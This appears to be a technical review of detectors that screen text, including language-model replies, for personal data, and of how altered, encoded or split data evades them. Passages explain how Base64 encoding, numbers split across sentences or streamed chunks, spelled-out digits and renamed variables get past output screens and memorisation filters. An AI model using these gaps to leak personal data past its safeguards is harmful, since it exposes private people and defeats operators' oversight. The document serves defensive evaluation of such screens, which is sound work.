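Privacy Filter lost about two thirds of its score under the stricter rule, but part of the drop comes from how the benchmark divides names. The benchmark counts "Dana Reyes" three times, as a full name, a given name and a family name. Privacy Filter can't mark overlapping spans, so if it marks the full name correctly, it can match only one of the three exactly.

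*REDACT* also labels every item as complete, partial or obfuscated. A partial item might be "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number. Presidio found 23% of complete items but only 2% of partial ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

Presidio scored only 23% even though complete items were in their ordinary form, partly because it scored close to zero on many of the 51 types. Some of these types, such as religion, have no format for a pattern to match. When Yashwant and colleagues ran Presidio on their synthetic résumés, it found every item. A detector's score on plain text can therefore range from 23% to 100% depending on the languages and types of data, so it is risky to compare its recall on altered data in one test with its recall on plain data in another.

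The fall from 23% to 2% within *REDACT* is stronger evidence, though the partial items aren't partial versions of the complete ones. The researchers built a tool that can keep the values the same while changing one other condition, but they haven't yet published results from it. It makes sense that patterns do badly on partial items, because a rule for nine-digit numbers can't match four digits.

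These partial items are also different from reformatted data. A reader can recover Dana's full number from "two zero two, five five five, zero one four two", but not from "a number ending in 0142". The result matters more for the fragments the Pythia models produced, such as a correct area code followed by wrong digits. Developers disagree about whether a detector should flag fragments. Hsu and Berlin note that some datasets label the last four digits of a card number and others don't. Their detector flags partly masked numbers so an operator can decide what to do with them.

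The "obfuscated" category is harder still to interpret because it includes both masks such as "[NAME]", which replace personal data, and scanning errors, such as a zero read as the letter O. An output screen has no need to catch "[NAME]", but a scanned phone number with one wrong character could still lead to its owner. Presidio found 7% of obfuscated items, and the paper doesn't give separate figures for masks and scanning errors. It also doesn't state the language models' recall on obfuscated items, noting only that masks were harder for them than partial items.

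The category may also penalise detectors for working as intended. OpenAI tells users that Privacy Filter should not label placeholders, but the benchmark would record a miss if the filter ignored "[NAME]".

The language models may have done slightly better than their scores suggest. As in Uppala's test of GPT-4o, an item counted only if the model's copy matched the original text, so a model that corrected a scanning error would have lost credit. Both models are also weaker than the best ones now available, so a current model could probably do better.

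### Ordinary numbers in messy text

Zafar and Nowaczyk compared Presidio with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model from 2024, on 100 tidy passages and 560 messy ones. The messy passages lack punctuation or contain slang, abbreviations, spelling mistakes or a mixture of languages. The table gives recall on tidy text, then on messy text.

| Type | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 92.2% |
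| IP address | 100% → 100% | 100% → 86.3% |
| Email address | 100% → 95.2% | 100% → 93.8% |
| Phone number | 80.0% → 76.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Card number | 90.0% → 70.0% | 100% → 54.3% |
| Person's name | 96.7% → 95.1% | 73.3% → 77.7% |

Presidio seems to do far better here than in *REDACT*, and it beats the language model on several types, but most of the mess is in the text around the values. In one passage, a Social Security number with its usual hyphens follows a name and address with no punctuation between them. A pattern ignores the surrounding text unless it has a rule about keywords, so it finds this number as easily as it would in a tidy sentence. Presidio's 100% therefore shows that patterns cope with untidy sentences, but not that they can recognise a Social Security number with its digits written as words.

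Presidio did worse when the values themselves had an unusual form. Besides the spelled-out email addresses, it missed phone numbers with extensions, such as one ending in "x84895". The extensions also explain why it missed some phone numbers in the tidy passages. It missed card numbers because their separators were missing or unusual. Qwen found every phone number, including those with extensions.

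Qwen would work better as a screen than its card results suggest. It often found the number but labelled it a Social Security number, which counts as a miss because the type is wrong. A screen that masks every kind of personal data would still have hidden the number. Presidio's misses on card numbers are more serious, because a number that matches no pattern stays visible. If most of Qwen's errors were wrong labels, as Zafar and Nowaczyk's description implies, Qwen may have located more of the card numbers than Presidio did.

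Presidio had perfect recall on dates of birth, but its precision on these dates in the messy text was only 49.2%, because it also labelled isolated numbers such as "6574" as dates.

Qwen had its largest advantage on spelling mistakes, with an F1 of 86.9% compared with 65.9% for Presidio. Zafar and Nowaczyk suggest that Qwen learned to tolerate misspellings from the internet text in its training data. The misspelled items in this test are words such as "jonh smth" and "san franciso", so the result is better evidence about altered names and places than about altered numbers.

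Qwen also failed in ways that had nothing to do with how the personal data was formatted. On 14 of the 560 messy passages, it didn't return valid JSON, the structured format the software expected, so the software couldn't extract any items. It returned an empty list for some very informal sentences, including one that contained a complete email address with an ordinary @ sign, which a simple pattern would have matched.

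Across all the messy text, Qwen's recall was 78.7% and Presidio's was 78.0%. Qwen's higher overall F1 came almost entirely from raising fewer false alarms.

### Bracketed addresses in a model's output

*CTIGuardian* comes closest to the situation of an operator screening a model that has memorised its training data. Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on reports about cyberattacks, prompted it to reveal what it had memorised, and tested ways of cleaning its output. Such reports often contain altered addresses, like "10[.]10[.]1[.]1" for the IP address 10.10.1.1.

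The researchers first extended Presidio with patterns for common bracketed forms. As an alternative, they gave GPT-4o mini a few examples of sensitive text paired with cleaned versions and asked it to rewrite the output in the same way. The examples included the bracketed forms that the extra Presidio patterns covered.

The published leakage rates count only exact copies of values from the training set, so they don't measure how much altered data the detectors catch. Before any cleaning, one of the two trained models revealed 13.5% of the IP addresses and 13.6% of the email addresses in its training data. These rates fell to zero when GPT-4o mini screened both the prompts and the output. But if the model had added brackets to an address, the count would have excluded it both before and after screening.

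The paper gives one worked example of altered addresses, in which the model's output contains email and IP addresses with square, round and curly brackets. The extended version of Presidio removed several but left fragments such as "192(.)168" and "(at)hotmail(dot)com". GPT-4o mini removed them all, including forms that weren't among its examples. Batan Arachchige and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mini learned the general idea, but Presidio's patterns covered only specific cases.

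That is plausible, but one passage can't establish a detection rate. The comparison also doesn't measure detection alone, because GPT-4o mini rewrote the text while Presidio only masked parts of it. GPT-4o mini reduced a passage listing servers, email providers and a domain to two short, general sentences. A model that cuts most of the detail will remove most of the addresses, whether or not it recognised each one.

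GPT-4o mini took an average of 1.23 seconds to clean each response by rewriting it, a delay that users would notice in a live chat.

### Finding a disguised number and reading it

In an older study of phone numbers from escort advertisements, Chambers and colleagues compared rules and trained models on the same altered data. They trained several small neural networks on 100,000 artificially disguised numbers, then tested them on the 250 numbers chosen or written to defeat the rule-based extractor.

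The best network labels each character as part of a particular digit or as filler. It recovered all ten digits of 48.2% of the numbers. It scored 83.4% with partial credit for near misses, based on the same edit distance as ParrotScore, which corresponds to about 1.7 errors per number on average. The rules had found nothing, so everything the network recovered was additional.

Unfamiliar symbols were a major weakness. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the characters with look-alikes that weren't in the training data, the best network without a visual component fully recovered only 17.6% of the numbers. A version given small pictures of the characters, which it could use to recognise unfamiliar symbols by shape, fully recovered 33.3%. Privacy Filter's 90.7% recall on look-alike symbols isn't comparable, because it only had to mark the value, not work out which digit or letter each symbol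 represented.

An output screen has that easier task too, because it can hide Dana's number by finding where it begins and ends, without identifying its digits. Chambers and colleagues also tested whether their networks could locate artificially disguised numbers inserted into real advertisements. After training on numbers surrounded by real advertisement text, the networks selected a stretch containing the whole number at least 98% of the time. However, every advertisement contained a number, so the experiment didn't measure how often the networks would mark harmless text.

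These networks date from 2019 and are tiny by current standards, but the results still show that a detector can be much better at locating a disguised number than at reading it. The 48.2% is the relevant figure for an investigator who wants to link advertisements, because that requires the exact digits. It probably understates how well a similar model would work as a screen.

### Users who keep changing the format

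Users of Roblox, an online gaming platform, send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, and some try to get phone numbers or account names past its filters by deliberately altering them. Roblox (2025) describes a classifier that judges whole snippets of conversation instead of marking spans. On an internal test set of English chat, the classifier found 98% of the conversations involving personal data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The same rate on ordinary Roblox messages would produce about 61 million false alarms a day.

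Roblox looks for new alterations for its training data by checking users who set off the filter once but not in their next conversation, since they may have found a way around it. It also prompts language models to vary known examples, such as by turning the digits 346 into "threefour6".

A second version followed in 2026. On an updated internal test set, Roblox measured an F1 of 90.5% for the new model and 63.4% for the original, which had scored 94.3% on the earlier English test. New ways of evading the filter may explain some of that drop, but the test also changed. The second version covers many more languages and, unlike the first, can use messages from other people in the conversation.

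Privacy Filter scored only 21.0% on the updated set. This score is a poor measure of how it handles altered formats, because Roblox's classifier is also meant to catch users who ask for personal data or invite someone to another platform. A message such as "what's your number?" contains no personal data for Privacy Filter to mark. Piiranha, another detector that marks spans, got the same score. A detector that flagged every message would also score 21.0% if about 12% of messages broke the rules, so flagging everything may have been the best setting for both detectors on this set.

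Retraining could improve Privacy Filter on a particular kind of text. OpenAI raised the model's F1 on SPY, the collection of legal and medical questions, from 54.5% to 87.9% by training it on 1% of SPY's training examples. Uppala found that a standard multilingual model overtook the original Privacy Filter on synthetic English text after training on about 500 labelled examples. Neither OpenAI nor Uppala tested whether a similar amount of training would help with spaced-out numbers or digits written as words.

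## Can encoded or split personal data be caught?

Software can catch an encoded phone number if it decodes the text before searching it, and decoding takes very little computation. A split number is harder to catch because the detector needs all the pieces together, along with any words that explain them. Many detectors check a reply in sections, or check each reply on its own, and this can separate pieces that a reader would easily put together.

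### Decode first, then search

OpenAI Guardrails is a toolkit for checking the text that enters and leaves a language model. OpenAI's *Contains PII*, the manual page for the TypeScript version, describes a pattern filter that prepares the text before searching it. For the line "Dana Reyes, phone MjAyLTU1NS0wMTQy", it would work like this:

1. The software applies NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion that replaces variants of a character with the ordinary form. This turns full-width digits into plain ones, so the filter avoids the problem that API7's gateway has with them. Dana's line contains no such variants.
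2. It removes zero-width characters, which are invisible on the screen but can interrupt a pattern. Dana's line has none of these either.
3. It runs its patterns and finds no phone number.
4. If the operator has switched on decoding, it looks for text that could be in Base64, URL encoding or hexadecimal, and decodes it. "MjAyLTU1NS0wMTQy" becomes "202-555-0142".
5. It runs the patterns again on the decoded text, finds the phone number and traces it back to the 16 encoded characters in the original line.

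URL encoding replaces characters with special meanings in web addresses with a percent sign and a code, so the @ in an email address becomes %40. It normally doesn't change digits or hyphens, so Dana's number would look the same in a link. Hexadecimal writes every character as a two-character code, which makes her number 24 characters long.

Many ordinary words are also valid Base64. "Plumbing", for example, decodes to six meaningless bytes. This rarely causes a false alarm, because the decoded text must also match a pattern. The chance that 12 random bytes would match `\d{3}-\d{3}-\d{4}` is less than one in 10¹⁸. When the decoded text does match, the original string was almost certainly encoded text, although the number in it may be an order reference or an invented example.

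Decoding is off by default. The manual shows the software finding an email address in both Base64 and hexadecimal once the option is on, but gives no detection rates. The Python version uses Presidio instead of OpenAI's own patterns. OpenAI's *Contains PII* page for that version lists the same option, also off by default.

To screen output, an operator has to change a second setting so that the software blocks the whole reply when it detects personal data. By default, the software masks the data and lets the rest of the text through, but masking doesn't work on a model's replies. If Dana's encoded number appeared at the end of a long answer about plumbing, the user would lose the entire answer.

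Text can have more than one layer of encoding when a program encodes a file that already contains encoded text. OpenAI's manual describes a single round of decoding. Help Net Security's *Betterleaks* reports that Betterleaks, an open-source scanner for leaked passwords and keys, handles doubly and triply encoded secrets by default.

Decoding also doesn't improve the detector that searches the decoded text. The TypeScript version no longer looks for names by default, because its pattern matched any two capitalised words, such as "New York". If Dana's whole record were in Base64, the software could decode it and find her phone number, but by default it would not flag her name. A context detector could look for both if it received the decoded text, which would also include the word "phone" as context.

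### Asking a model to read the code

A language model can sometimes read Base64 without a decoder, but it can also guess wrongly. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answered a question about someone's taxpayer number with only a Base64 string, which decoded to the harmless text "Aladdin:open sesame".

An ordinary Base64 decoder showed that the string contained no taxpayer number, but several guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe, treated it as personal data. One model's output gave the decoded string as "123456789" and described it as resembling a taxpayer number. Another model classified the reply as containing a taxpayer number. A general model correctly found no disclosure in the same reply, but its reasoning was wrong because it assumed that the number was there and that encoding it didn't count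 as revealing it.

Nakka and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often guard models misread encoded text. Most of the models were also small, with around 8 billion parameters. Larger models seem to cope better with simple encodings. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested commercial models on the related task of finding traces of a cyberattack, such as the address of an attacker's server, in program code. Most did well when the code was encoded in Base64.

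*PrivacyEvalClaw* uses an agent that can call 33 tools, including guard models, pattern detectors and decoders for Base64, Morse code and several simple ciphers. The agent used the decoders only when a reply appeared to be encoded or transformed. On 350 human-labelled replies, one version of the agent agreed with the label 81.1% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 80.3%. A version with a stronger underlying model reached 85.4%. These figures cover all kinds of replies, so they don't measure how much the decoders helped.

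The agent processed about 114,000 tokens per reply and cost about 15 times as much as a single judgement by the same model without tools, which used 2,300 tokens. That may be acceptable for auditing a sample of replies, but screening every reply would be expensive. Running a decoder before an ordinary detector costs almost nothing, but it works only for the codes included in the software. Nakka and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their agent, which may have little evidence to work with when it lacks a decoder for an encoding.

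### Measuring how random a string looks

Some detectors flag text that looks encoded without trying to read it. Many of them use Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the characters in a string are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string made up of a given character, and the sum covers every distinct character. The result is in bits per character. A string of identical characters has an entropy of zero, and a string of n characters has the highest entropy, log₂ n, when all its characters are different.

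In "MjAyLTU1NS0wMTQy", the characters M, y and T each appear twice and ten others appear once. M, y and T each contribute 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits, and the other ten each contribute 1/16 × 4 = 0.25 bits. The string's entropy is 1.125 + 2.5 = 3.625 bits per character.

Scanners that look for leaked passwords and keys in program code often use such a score. *detect-secrets*, an open-source scanner from Yelp, sets a default limit of 4.5 bits for Base64 strings and 3.0 for hexadecimal ones. No string shorter than 23 characters can reach 4.5 bits, because even 22 different characters score only log₂ 22, or about 4.46. Dana's 16-character string therefore could not reach the Base64 limit.

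| Text | Length after encoding | Entropy | Default limit | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's number in Base64 | 16 | 3.63 | 4.5 | No |
| Dana's number in hexadecimal | 24 | 2.35 | 3.0 | No |
| Dana's whole record in Base64 | 40 | 4.68 | 4.5 | Yes |

The hexadecimal version scores low despite its length because the code for every digit begins with a 3. The whole record exceeds the limit because it is longer and contains letters as well as digits. An entropy detector with these settings is therefore more likely to flag an encoded document than a single encoded phone number.

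A lower limit would catch shorter strings. Gitleaks, another scanner, uses 3.5 bits for its general rule, according to *Rare Not Random*, a post by its creator. Dana's Base64 string is just above that, but Gitleaks would test its entropy only if one of the scanner's patterns had already picked it out as a possible secret.

A limit of 3.5 bits still excludes any string shorter than 12 characters. Lowering the limit further would flag more ordinary text, since a word like "plumbing", with eight different letters, already scores 3 bits. The entropy score also can't distinguish encoded personal data from other random-looking text. *Rare Not Random* points out that a Base64 string, a password and a UUID (a long identifier that software generates automatically) can all have similar entropy.

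### Counting characters per token

Another way to detect unusual text is to use a language model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur most often in a large collection of text. Common words end up as one token, while unfamiliar strings stay split into many short ones, so encoded text tends to have fewer characters per token than ordinary text.

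Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) illustrate this in *Broken-Token* with a 613-character English passage. GPT-4o's tokenizer split the original into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After they replaced each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, the same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

They then took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and made five altered copies of each: in Base64, in binary, backwards, with shifted letters, and with some letters replaced by digits. For each of four tokenizers, they chose a threshold between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token and flagged any text below it. This separated the Base64 copies from the original prompts with 99.4% to 99.8% accuracy. The lowest accuracy for any alteration was 99.1%, for reversed text.

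Those figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same texts they tested it on. Each tokenizer's accuracy was the same for four of the five alterations, which suggests that nearly all the errors in those comparisons were ordinary prompts that the method wrongly flagged. If so, the false alarm rate with GPT-4o's tokenizer was about 0.8%.

Zychlinski and Kainan tested prompts, not model output, and encoded each prompt in full. A reply that leaks personal data may be mostly ordinary prose. If a reply of 1,200 characters takes 260 tokens, adding a Base64 phone number of 16 characters and 12 tokens lowers the average only from 4.6 to 4.5 characters per token, which is still far above the threshold.

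For mixed text, the researchers propose checking a small window that moves through the text, and show an example with a five-token window. They report that the method works on texts as short as about three tokens, but give no error rates for the moving window. The moving window would probably flag many ordinary numbers. For example, a tokenizer might split Dana's unencoded number into six tokens (202, a hyphen, 555, another hyphen, 014 and 2). The number has 12 characters, so it averages 2.0 characters per token, which is below all four thresholds.

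Languages such as Chinese and Arabic cause a similar problem, since ordinary text in them also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer, from GPT-2, to recognise such text so that the filter doesn't mistake it for encoded English. They didn't test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

Characters per token seems to work better than entropy for picking out leaked passwords and keys. *Rare Not Random* compared the two on CredData, a collection of real secrets and harmless look-alikes from program code. Flagging strings with fewer than 2.5 characters per token found 98.6% of the secrets with a precision of 57.3%. An entropy threshold of 3.5 bits found 70.4% with a precision of 21.1%. Part of the difference comes from short strings. The password "mcjrx4" has only six characters, so its entropy can't exceed 2.6 bits, but it takes four tokens, or 1.5 characters per token.

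The comparison started from strings that people had already extracted and labelled, so it didn't measure how well either method would find secrets in running text. The 2.5 cutoff also came from looking at the same data. Even so, more than four in ten of the strings flagged by the better method were not secrets. Discarding strings that contained two or more common words raised precision to 80.4% and lowered recall to 95.8%.

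Context detectors may also flag random-looking strings. On CredData, Privacy Filter caught 96.5% of the tokens in real secrets, with a precision of 74.7%. OpenAI warns that the filter sometimes masks harmless hashes, placeholders and sample passwords because they resemble secrets. It might mask Dana's Base64 string as a possible password, which would hide her number under the wrong label. This is a guess, because none of the nine altered formats OpenAI tested was an encoding such as Base64.

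An alarm from any of these methods shows that a string is unusual, not that it contains personal data. Chatbot replies often include such strings for legitimate reasons, for example when a programmer asks for a sample web page with an embedded image. An alarm is therefore better used to trigger a set of decoders than to block the reply.

A screen can reverse the encodings it tries, but it can't read any of the content of properly encrypted text without the key. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, the commercial models that did well on Base64 failed to find the same indicators of compromise after encryption. A better detector of personal data would not change that.

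### A value far from its explanation

Splitting can separate a value from the words that explain it, even if the value stays in one piece. OpenAI tested this with what it calls one-hop examples. In one, the writer says that "marigold" will refer to an electricity account number. After a long stretch of unrelated text, the writer says that "marigold" is 7281-0543-98217. To recognise the number as an account number, a detector has to connect it to the earlier sentence.

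Privacy Filter's recall fell as the distance between the two sentences grew. OpenAI suggests the training data contained too few such examples.

The model's design probably contributes too, although OpenAI doesn't make this connection. Each layer reaches only 128 tokens in either direction, so information from farther away has to pass through other tokens. If the explanation is 500 tokens before the number, the information that "marigold" means an account number needs at least four layers to reach the number, and it has to pass through at least three intermediate tokens, which may belong to sentences about something else.

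More training examples could teach the model to make this connection over moderate distances, but training alone wouldn't help beyond the 1,024 tokens it can process at once. A general language model that can draw on the whole conversation might make the connection, but it would cost more to run.

The test provides little evidence about Dana's split number, "202-555" in one sentence and "0142" in the next. Those pieces are only a few tokens apart, well within Privacy Filter's direct reach. The model could label both as parts of a phone number. Masking them would then hide the number, even though the model's labels can't link the two pieces. OpenAI hasn't published results for values split between sentences. In the closest test, which involved line breaks, the filter found about four fifths of the personal data.

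A screen that finds only one piece of a split phone number gives partial protection. If it masks "0142" in Dana's number but leaves "202-555", 10,000 numbers are possible. A reader can't easily call her but still learns her area code and exchange.

Software that reads line by line can also miss a value that crosses a line break. *detect-secrets* lists multi-line secrets among the things it won't catch. Betterleaks partly addresses this by removing line breaks from candidates shorter than 20 characters before counting their tokens, as a code sample in *Rare Not Random* shows.

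### Replies checked in pieces

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the words as the model writes them. A screen must then either hold back text until there is enough to check or check small pieces as they arrive.

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes how NeMo Guardrails, the company's toolkit for screening model input and output, checks a streamed reply. By default, it checks 200 new tokens at a time, along with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400.

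Because of this overlap, two pieces of a phone number no more than 50 tokens apart always appear together in at least one check. The chance that they appear together falls steadily at greater distances. The figures in the table hold if the first piece is equally likely to appear anywhere in a chunk.

| Distance between the pieces | Chance that one check includes both |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 tokens | 100% |
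| 100 tokens | 75% |
| 150 tokens | 50% |
| 200 tokens | 25% |
| 250 tokens or more | 0% |

The same limits apply to a number and its context clue. If the words "Dana's phone number" are 100 tokens before the digits, they would fall into separate checks in a quarter of replies, and the detector would have to recognise the number without the clue. Losing the clue can greatly reduce recall, as Privacy Filter's results on bare phone numbers show. A chunk can also end in the middle of a Base64 string. If it ends halfway through Dana's encoded number, the two parts decode to "202-55" and "5-0142", neither of which matches a phone pattern. The 50-token overlap lets the next check decode the complete string.

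Another default setting sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the check finds personal data, the software stops the stream and sends an error message, but the user has already received that chunk. An operator can reverse the order so that the user receives a chunk only after it passes.

Even when the software checks each chunk before sending it, part of a phone number split across two chunks can reach the user. Suppose the first chunk ends with "202-555" and the second starts with "0142". The first check may pass the incomplete number, so the user receives it. The second check includes text carried over from the first chunk and may detect the complete number, but it can block only the second chunk. To avoid this, the software would have to hold back the end of each chunk until after the next check.

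Longer chunks reduce the number of boundaries but increase the delay. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need more context, and warns that 128-token chunks allow faster responses but may miss problems that cross a boundary. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, checking each 200-token chunk before sending it delays the first words by two seconds, while waiting for a complete 1,000-token reply delays them by ten.

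If a detector checks the complete reply, chunk boundaries can't split the personal data in it. OpenAI Guardrails does this by default, and OpenAI recommends it where safety matters more than speed, according to *Streaming vs Blocking*. If the operator turns on streaming, the checks run while the reply is being displayed, so personal data may appear briefly before a check flags it. When Amazon Bedrock streams replies, its default mode holds back one or more chunks and checks them before sending them on, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026).

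### Conversations checked one reply at a time

Even a check of the complete reply misses information in the rest of the conversation. A model might give "202-555" in one reply and "0142" in the next because the user asked for the area code first. A screen that checks each reply alone receives two short strings of digits, neither a complete phone number, and may not receive the question that explains them.

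Checking the whole conversation puts the pieces in a single input, and Roblox's newer classifier already uses earlier messages in this way. However, this takes more computation as the conversation grows. If the screen rechecks everything after each of ten equally long replies, it processes the equivalent of 55 replies instead of 10. Checking only the last few replies would take less computation but would miss pieces that are farther apart.

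Joining the pieces into one text doesn't remove the detector's limits, such as a pattern filter's trouble with words between the digits or Privacy Filter's limited reach. The user has also already read the first piece by the time the second arrives, so the screen can only withhold the rest.

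## Do the detectors work as a screen on model output?

Any of these detectors can run on a model's replies, and several products already offer this. But few published recall and precision figures come from ordinary replies. Most come from documents, users' messages or synthetic sentences, where personal data is probably far more common than in a chatbot's answers.

### What changes when a model writes the text

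A bank that screens outgoing email can compare each message with its customer records. If a customer's phone number appears in both, the bank knows that the number is real and that it has to protect it. A chatbot's operator usually has no such list, and the same number can appear in a reply for several reasons.

| Origin of the number | Example request | Should a screen hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised from training text | "What is Dana Reyes's phone number?" | Yes |
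| Copied from the user's own message | "Add my number to this cover letter" | No |
| Published for anyone to use | "How do I call the tax office?" | No |
| Invented by the model | "Write a sample customer record" | Usually not |

The model could give the same one-line answer in all four cases, so a detector that receives only the reply can't distinguish them.

Invented details already complicated screening in 2022, when Anthropic prepared to publish conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from its AI assistant. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the researchers searched the conversations with regular expressions and checked a sample of the matches by hand. Some of the personal data was "hallucinated". One address matched no real location and had no public link to the person named. The researchers redacted that name and street anyway,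 and removed everything the expressions had matched.

That caution does little harm when publishing a dataset, but a live chatbot that followed the same rule would blank out every sample record a programmer asked for. It also couldn't look up each address to check whether it exists.

Public information causes a similar problem. Privacy Filter's phone label covers only numbers associated with a private person, but OpenAI warns that the filter sometimes masks public entities when the context is ambiguous. OpenAI has trained an internal version with separate labels for private and public information, so it can label an official state residence as a public address. This helps only if the reply contains enough context to tell whether an address is public or private, and a very short reply may not.

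Time for review is also limited. A DLP system can quarantine a suspicious file until someone has looked at it, but few people would wait for a reviewer in the middle of a chat.

### Matching replies against the training data

A model's developer does have a list of sorts in the training data. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that compares a model's output with that data. Before the model writes each token, the filter checks whether the token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the model has to choose a different token.

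To make the check fast, they used a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at zero. For each training sequence, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the software sets those bits to one. To check a new sequence, the software runs the same functions and looks at the bits they pick. If any bit is zero, the sequence was never stored. If all are one, it was probably stored, and the filter blocks it. The filter therefore never misses a stored sequence, but it occasionally blocks a new one because other sequences happened to set the same bits.

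Storage is not the main obstacle. For the Pile, which takes up 800 gigabytes, the filter needed 1.6 gigabytes to hold only the repeated ten-token sequences and 40.5 gigabytes to hold all of them. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* states that the largest Gemma 3 model was trained on 14 trillion tokens, about 37 times as many as the Pile contains. If the filter's size grows in proportion, holding every ten-token sequence from that data would take about 1.5 terabytes.

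The bigger problem is that a phone number can be shorter than the ten-token match the filter requires. Suppose the training text contained "Dana Reyes, phone 202-555-0142" and the number takes six tokens. If the model writes "You can reach her at 202-555-0142", the two texts share only those six tokens, so the filter lets the number through even though it isn't obfuscated. Lowering the minimum to six tokens would catch it but also block many common phrases.

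If the model does repeat the whole line, the filter changes only the token that would complete the match. If that token is the last digit, the user would still receive most of Dana's number, and the changed digit might turn it into somebody else's. In the experiments, the filter also contained only sequences that appeared at least ten times in the Pile, so it would not have included a number from a single web page.

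Ippolito and colleagues tested the filter on GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters, using passages from the Pile. The filter made the output less similar to the original text, but some of it was still a near-copy. Even without being prompted to evade the filter, the models produced near-copies that passed it because, for example, a word was misspelled or the punctuation or spacing was different. Many of the near-copies were lists of numbers.

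They found the same weakness in a commercial product. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched public code, and it seemed to require an overlap of about 150 characters. Copilot still reproduced a well-known piece of code when the prompt used French variable names. The tests used public code, so they don't measure leaks of personal data, but a filter with a 150-character minimum would never block Dana's 30-character record.

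Later work has mostly improved how researchers measure near-copies. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) argues that exact matching is too strict for long passages and counts close matches instead, but only if they are long enough to rule out coincidence. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* adds up the probabilities of all the continuations that are close enough to the original:

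p(z, ε) = Σ p(v), over every v with dist(v, z) ≤ ε

Here z is the original text, v is a possible continuation, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a match. With ε = 0, only an exact copy is a match.

Allowing small differences works well when matching a page of a novel but badly when matching a phone number. If one digit can be wrong, 90 other numbers also match Dana's. About 6.4 billion ten-digit numbers fit the US format, so an invented number would exactly match one on a list of one million real numbers about once in 6,400 tries. With one wrong digit allowed, it would match about once in 74 tries.

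A developer could instead extract the phone numbers from the training data, convert them to a standard form and look for exact matches in the model's replies. The screen would still need a format-independent detector to find the number in a reply and convert it to the same form. But the list would help separate memorised numbers from invented ones, which a context detector can't do reliably. The list would contain errors, since most of the phone numbers that Subramani and colleagues flagged in the Pile were false positives, even with improved patterns.

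Only someone with the training data can build such a list. Companies that download an open model usually don't get its training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes the training data only in general terms, as a collection that includes web documents, code, images and audio.

### Google's DLP service on memorised text

Google has run its own DLP service, Sensitive Data Protection, on text that its models had memorised. For *Gemma 2* (2024), the service detected no high-severity personal data, but it detected lower-severity data in 0.00026% of the memorised text. It detected no personal data at any severity for Gemma 3 in March 2025 or for the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models that July. The Gemma 4 report, from July 2026, gives no such measurement and mentions only that Google filtered certain personal information out of the training data.

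The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* states that the service ignores context and raises many false alarms, so Google expects the reported figures to be too high. This overestimation makes a result of zero more convincing for personal data in its usual form.

The result doesn't extend to altered data, because Google ran the service only on exact copies and near-copies within its 10% limit. If a model had written Dana's number in words, that change alone could have exceeded the limit and kept the passage from reaching the service.

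The amount of text Google checked is also unclear. If it had checked 1,000 memorised passages and found no personal data, the true share containing personal data could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The Gemma 2 figure of 0.00026%, or about one in 385,000, suggests Google checked far more than that. But Google may have divided by all the passages it tested, including those the model had not memorised.

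Google used the service to evaluate its models, and nobody checked what the service itself missed. The reports are therefore good evidence that these models rarely repeat personal data word for word, but weak evidence that a DLP product would catch it if they did.

### How well detectors cope with unfamiliar text

OpenAI retrained Privacy Filter on different shares of the training examples in SPY, the set of synthetic legal and medical questions. The results show how much worse a detector can perform on a new kind of text and how quickly training can restore its performance.

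| Share of training examples used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 79.5% | 54.5% |
| 1% | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| 10% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

Most of the early improvement was in precision, as training taught the filter to mark only the details of the person asking the question.

An output screen needs a similar rule, since it should hide a stranger's number but leave the user's own. In SPY, a phrase such as "my number" can show whose number it is, but a model's reply may contain no sign that the model memorised a number.

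Real training examples would also be hard to collect. If one reply in 1,000 contained memorised personal data, an operator would have to check about 500,000 replies to find 500 examples. Synthetic examples are much easier to produce, but the operator would have to guess what real leaks look like.

Without retraining, detectors' results vary widely even between datasets that seem similar. Uppala tested Privacy Filter on 32 datasets in 14 languages. Its F1 was 86% on AI4Privacy, but only 60% on customer support messages and 56% on the synthetic dataset Nemotron. The tests did not include model replies, so it would be risky to use any of these figures to predict performance on them.

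### A detector built for chatbot traffic

*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a family of small models designed to screen a language model's input and output. They check for harmful content and mark personal data in a single pass through the text. The models have 145 to 209 million parameters, and the two smaller ones took about 0.02 seconds per request when handling one at a time. Under heavy load on one data-centre graphics card, the fastest setup handled 194 requests a second, and 99% of them took no more than 0.9 seconds.

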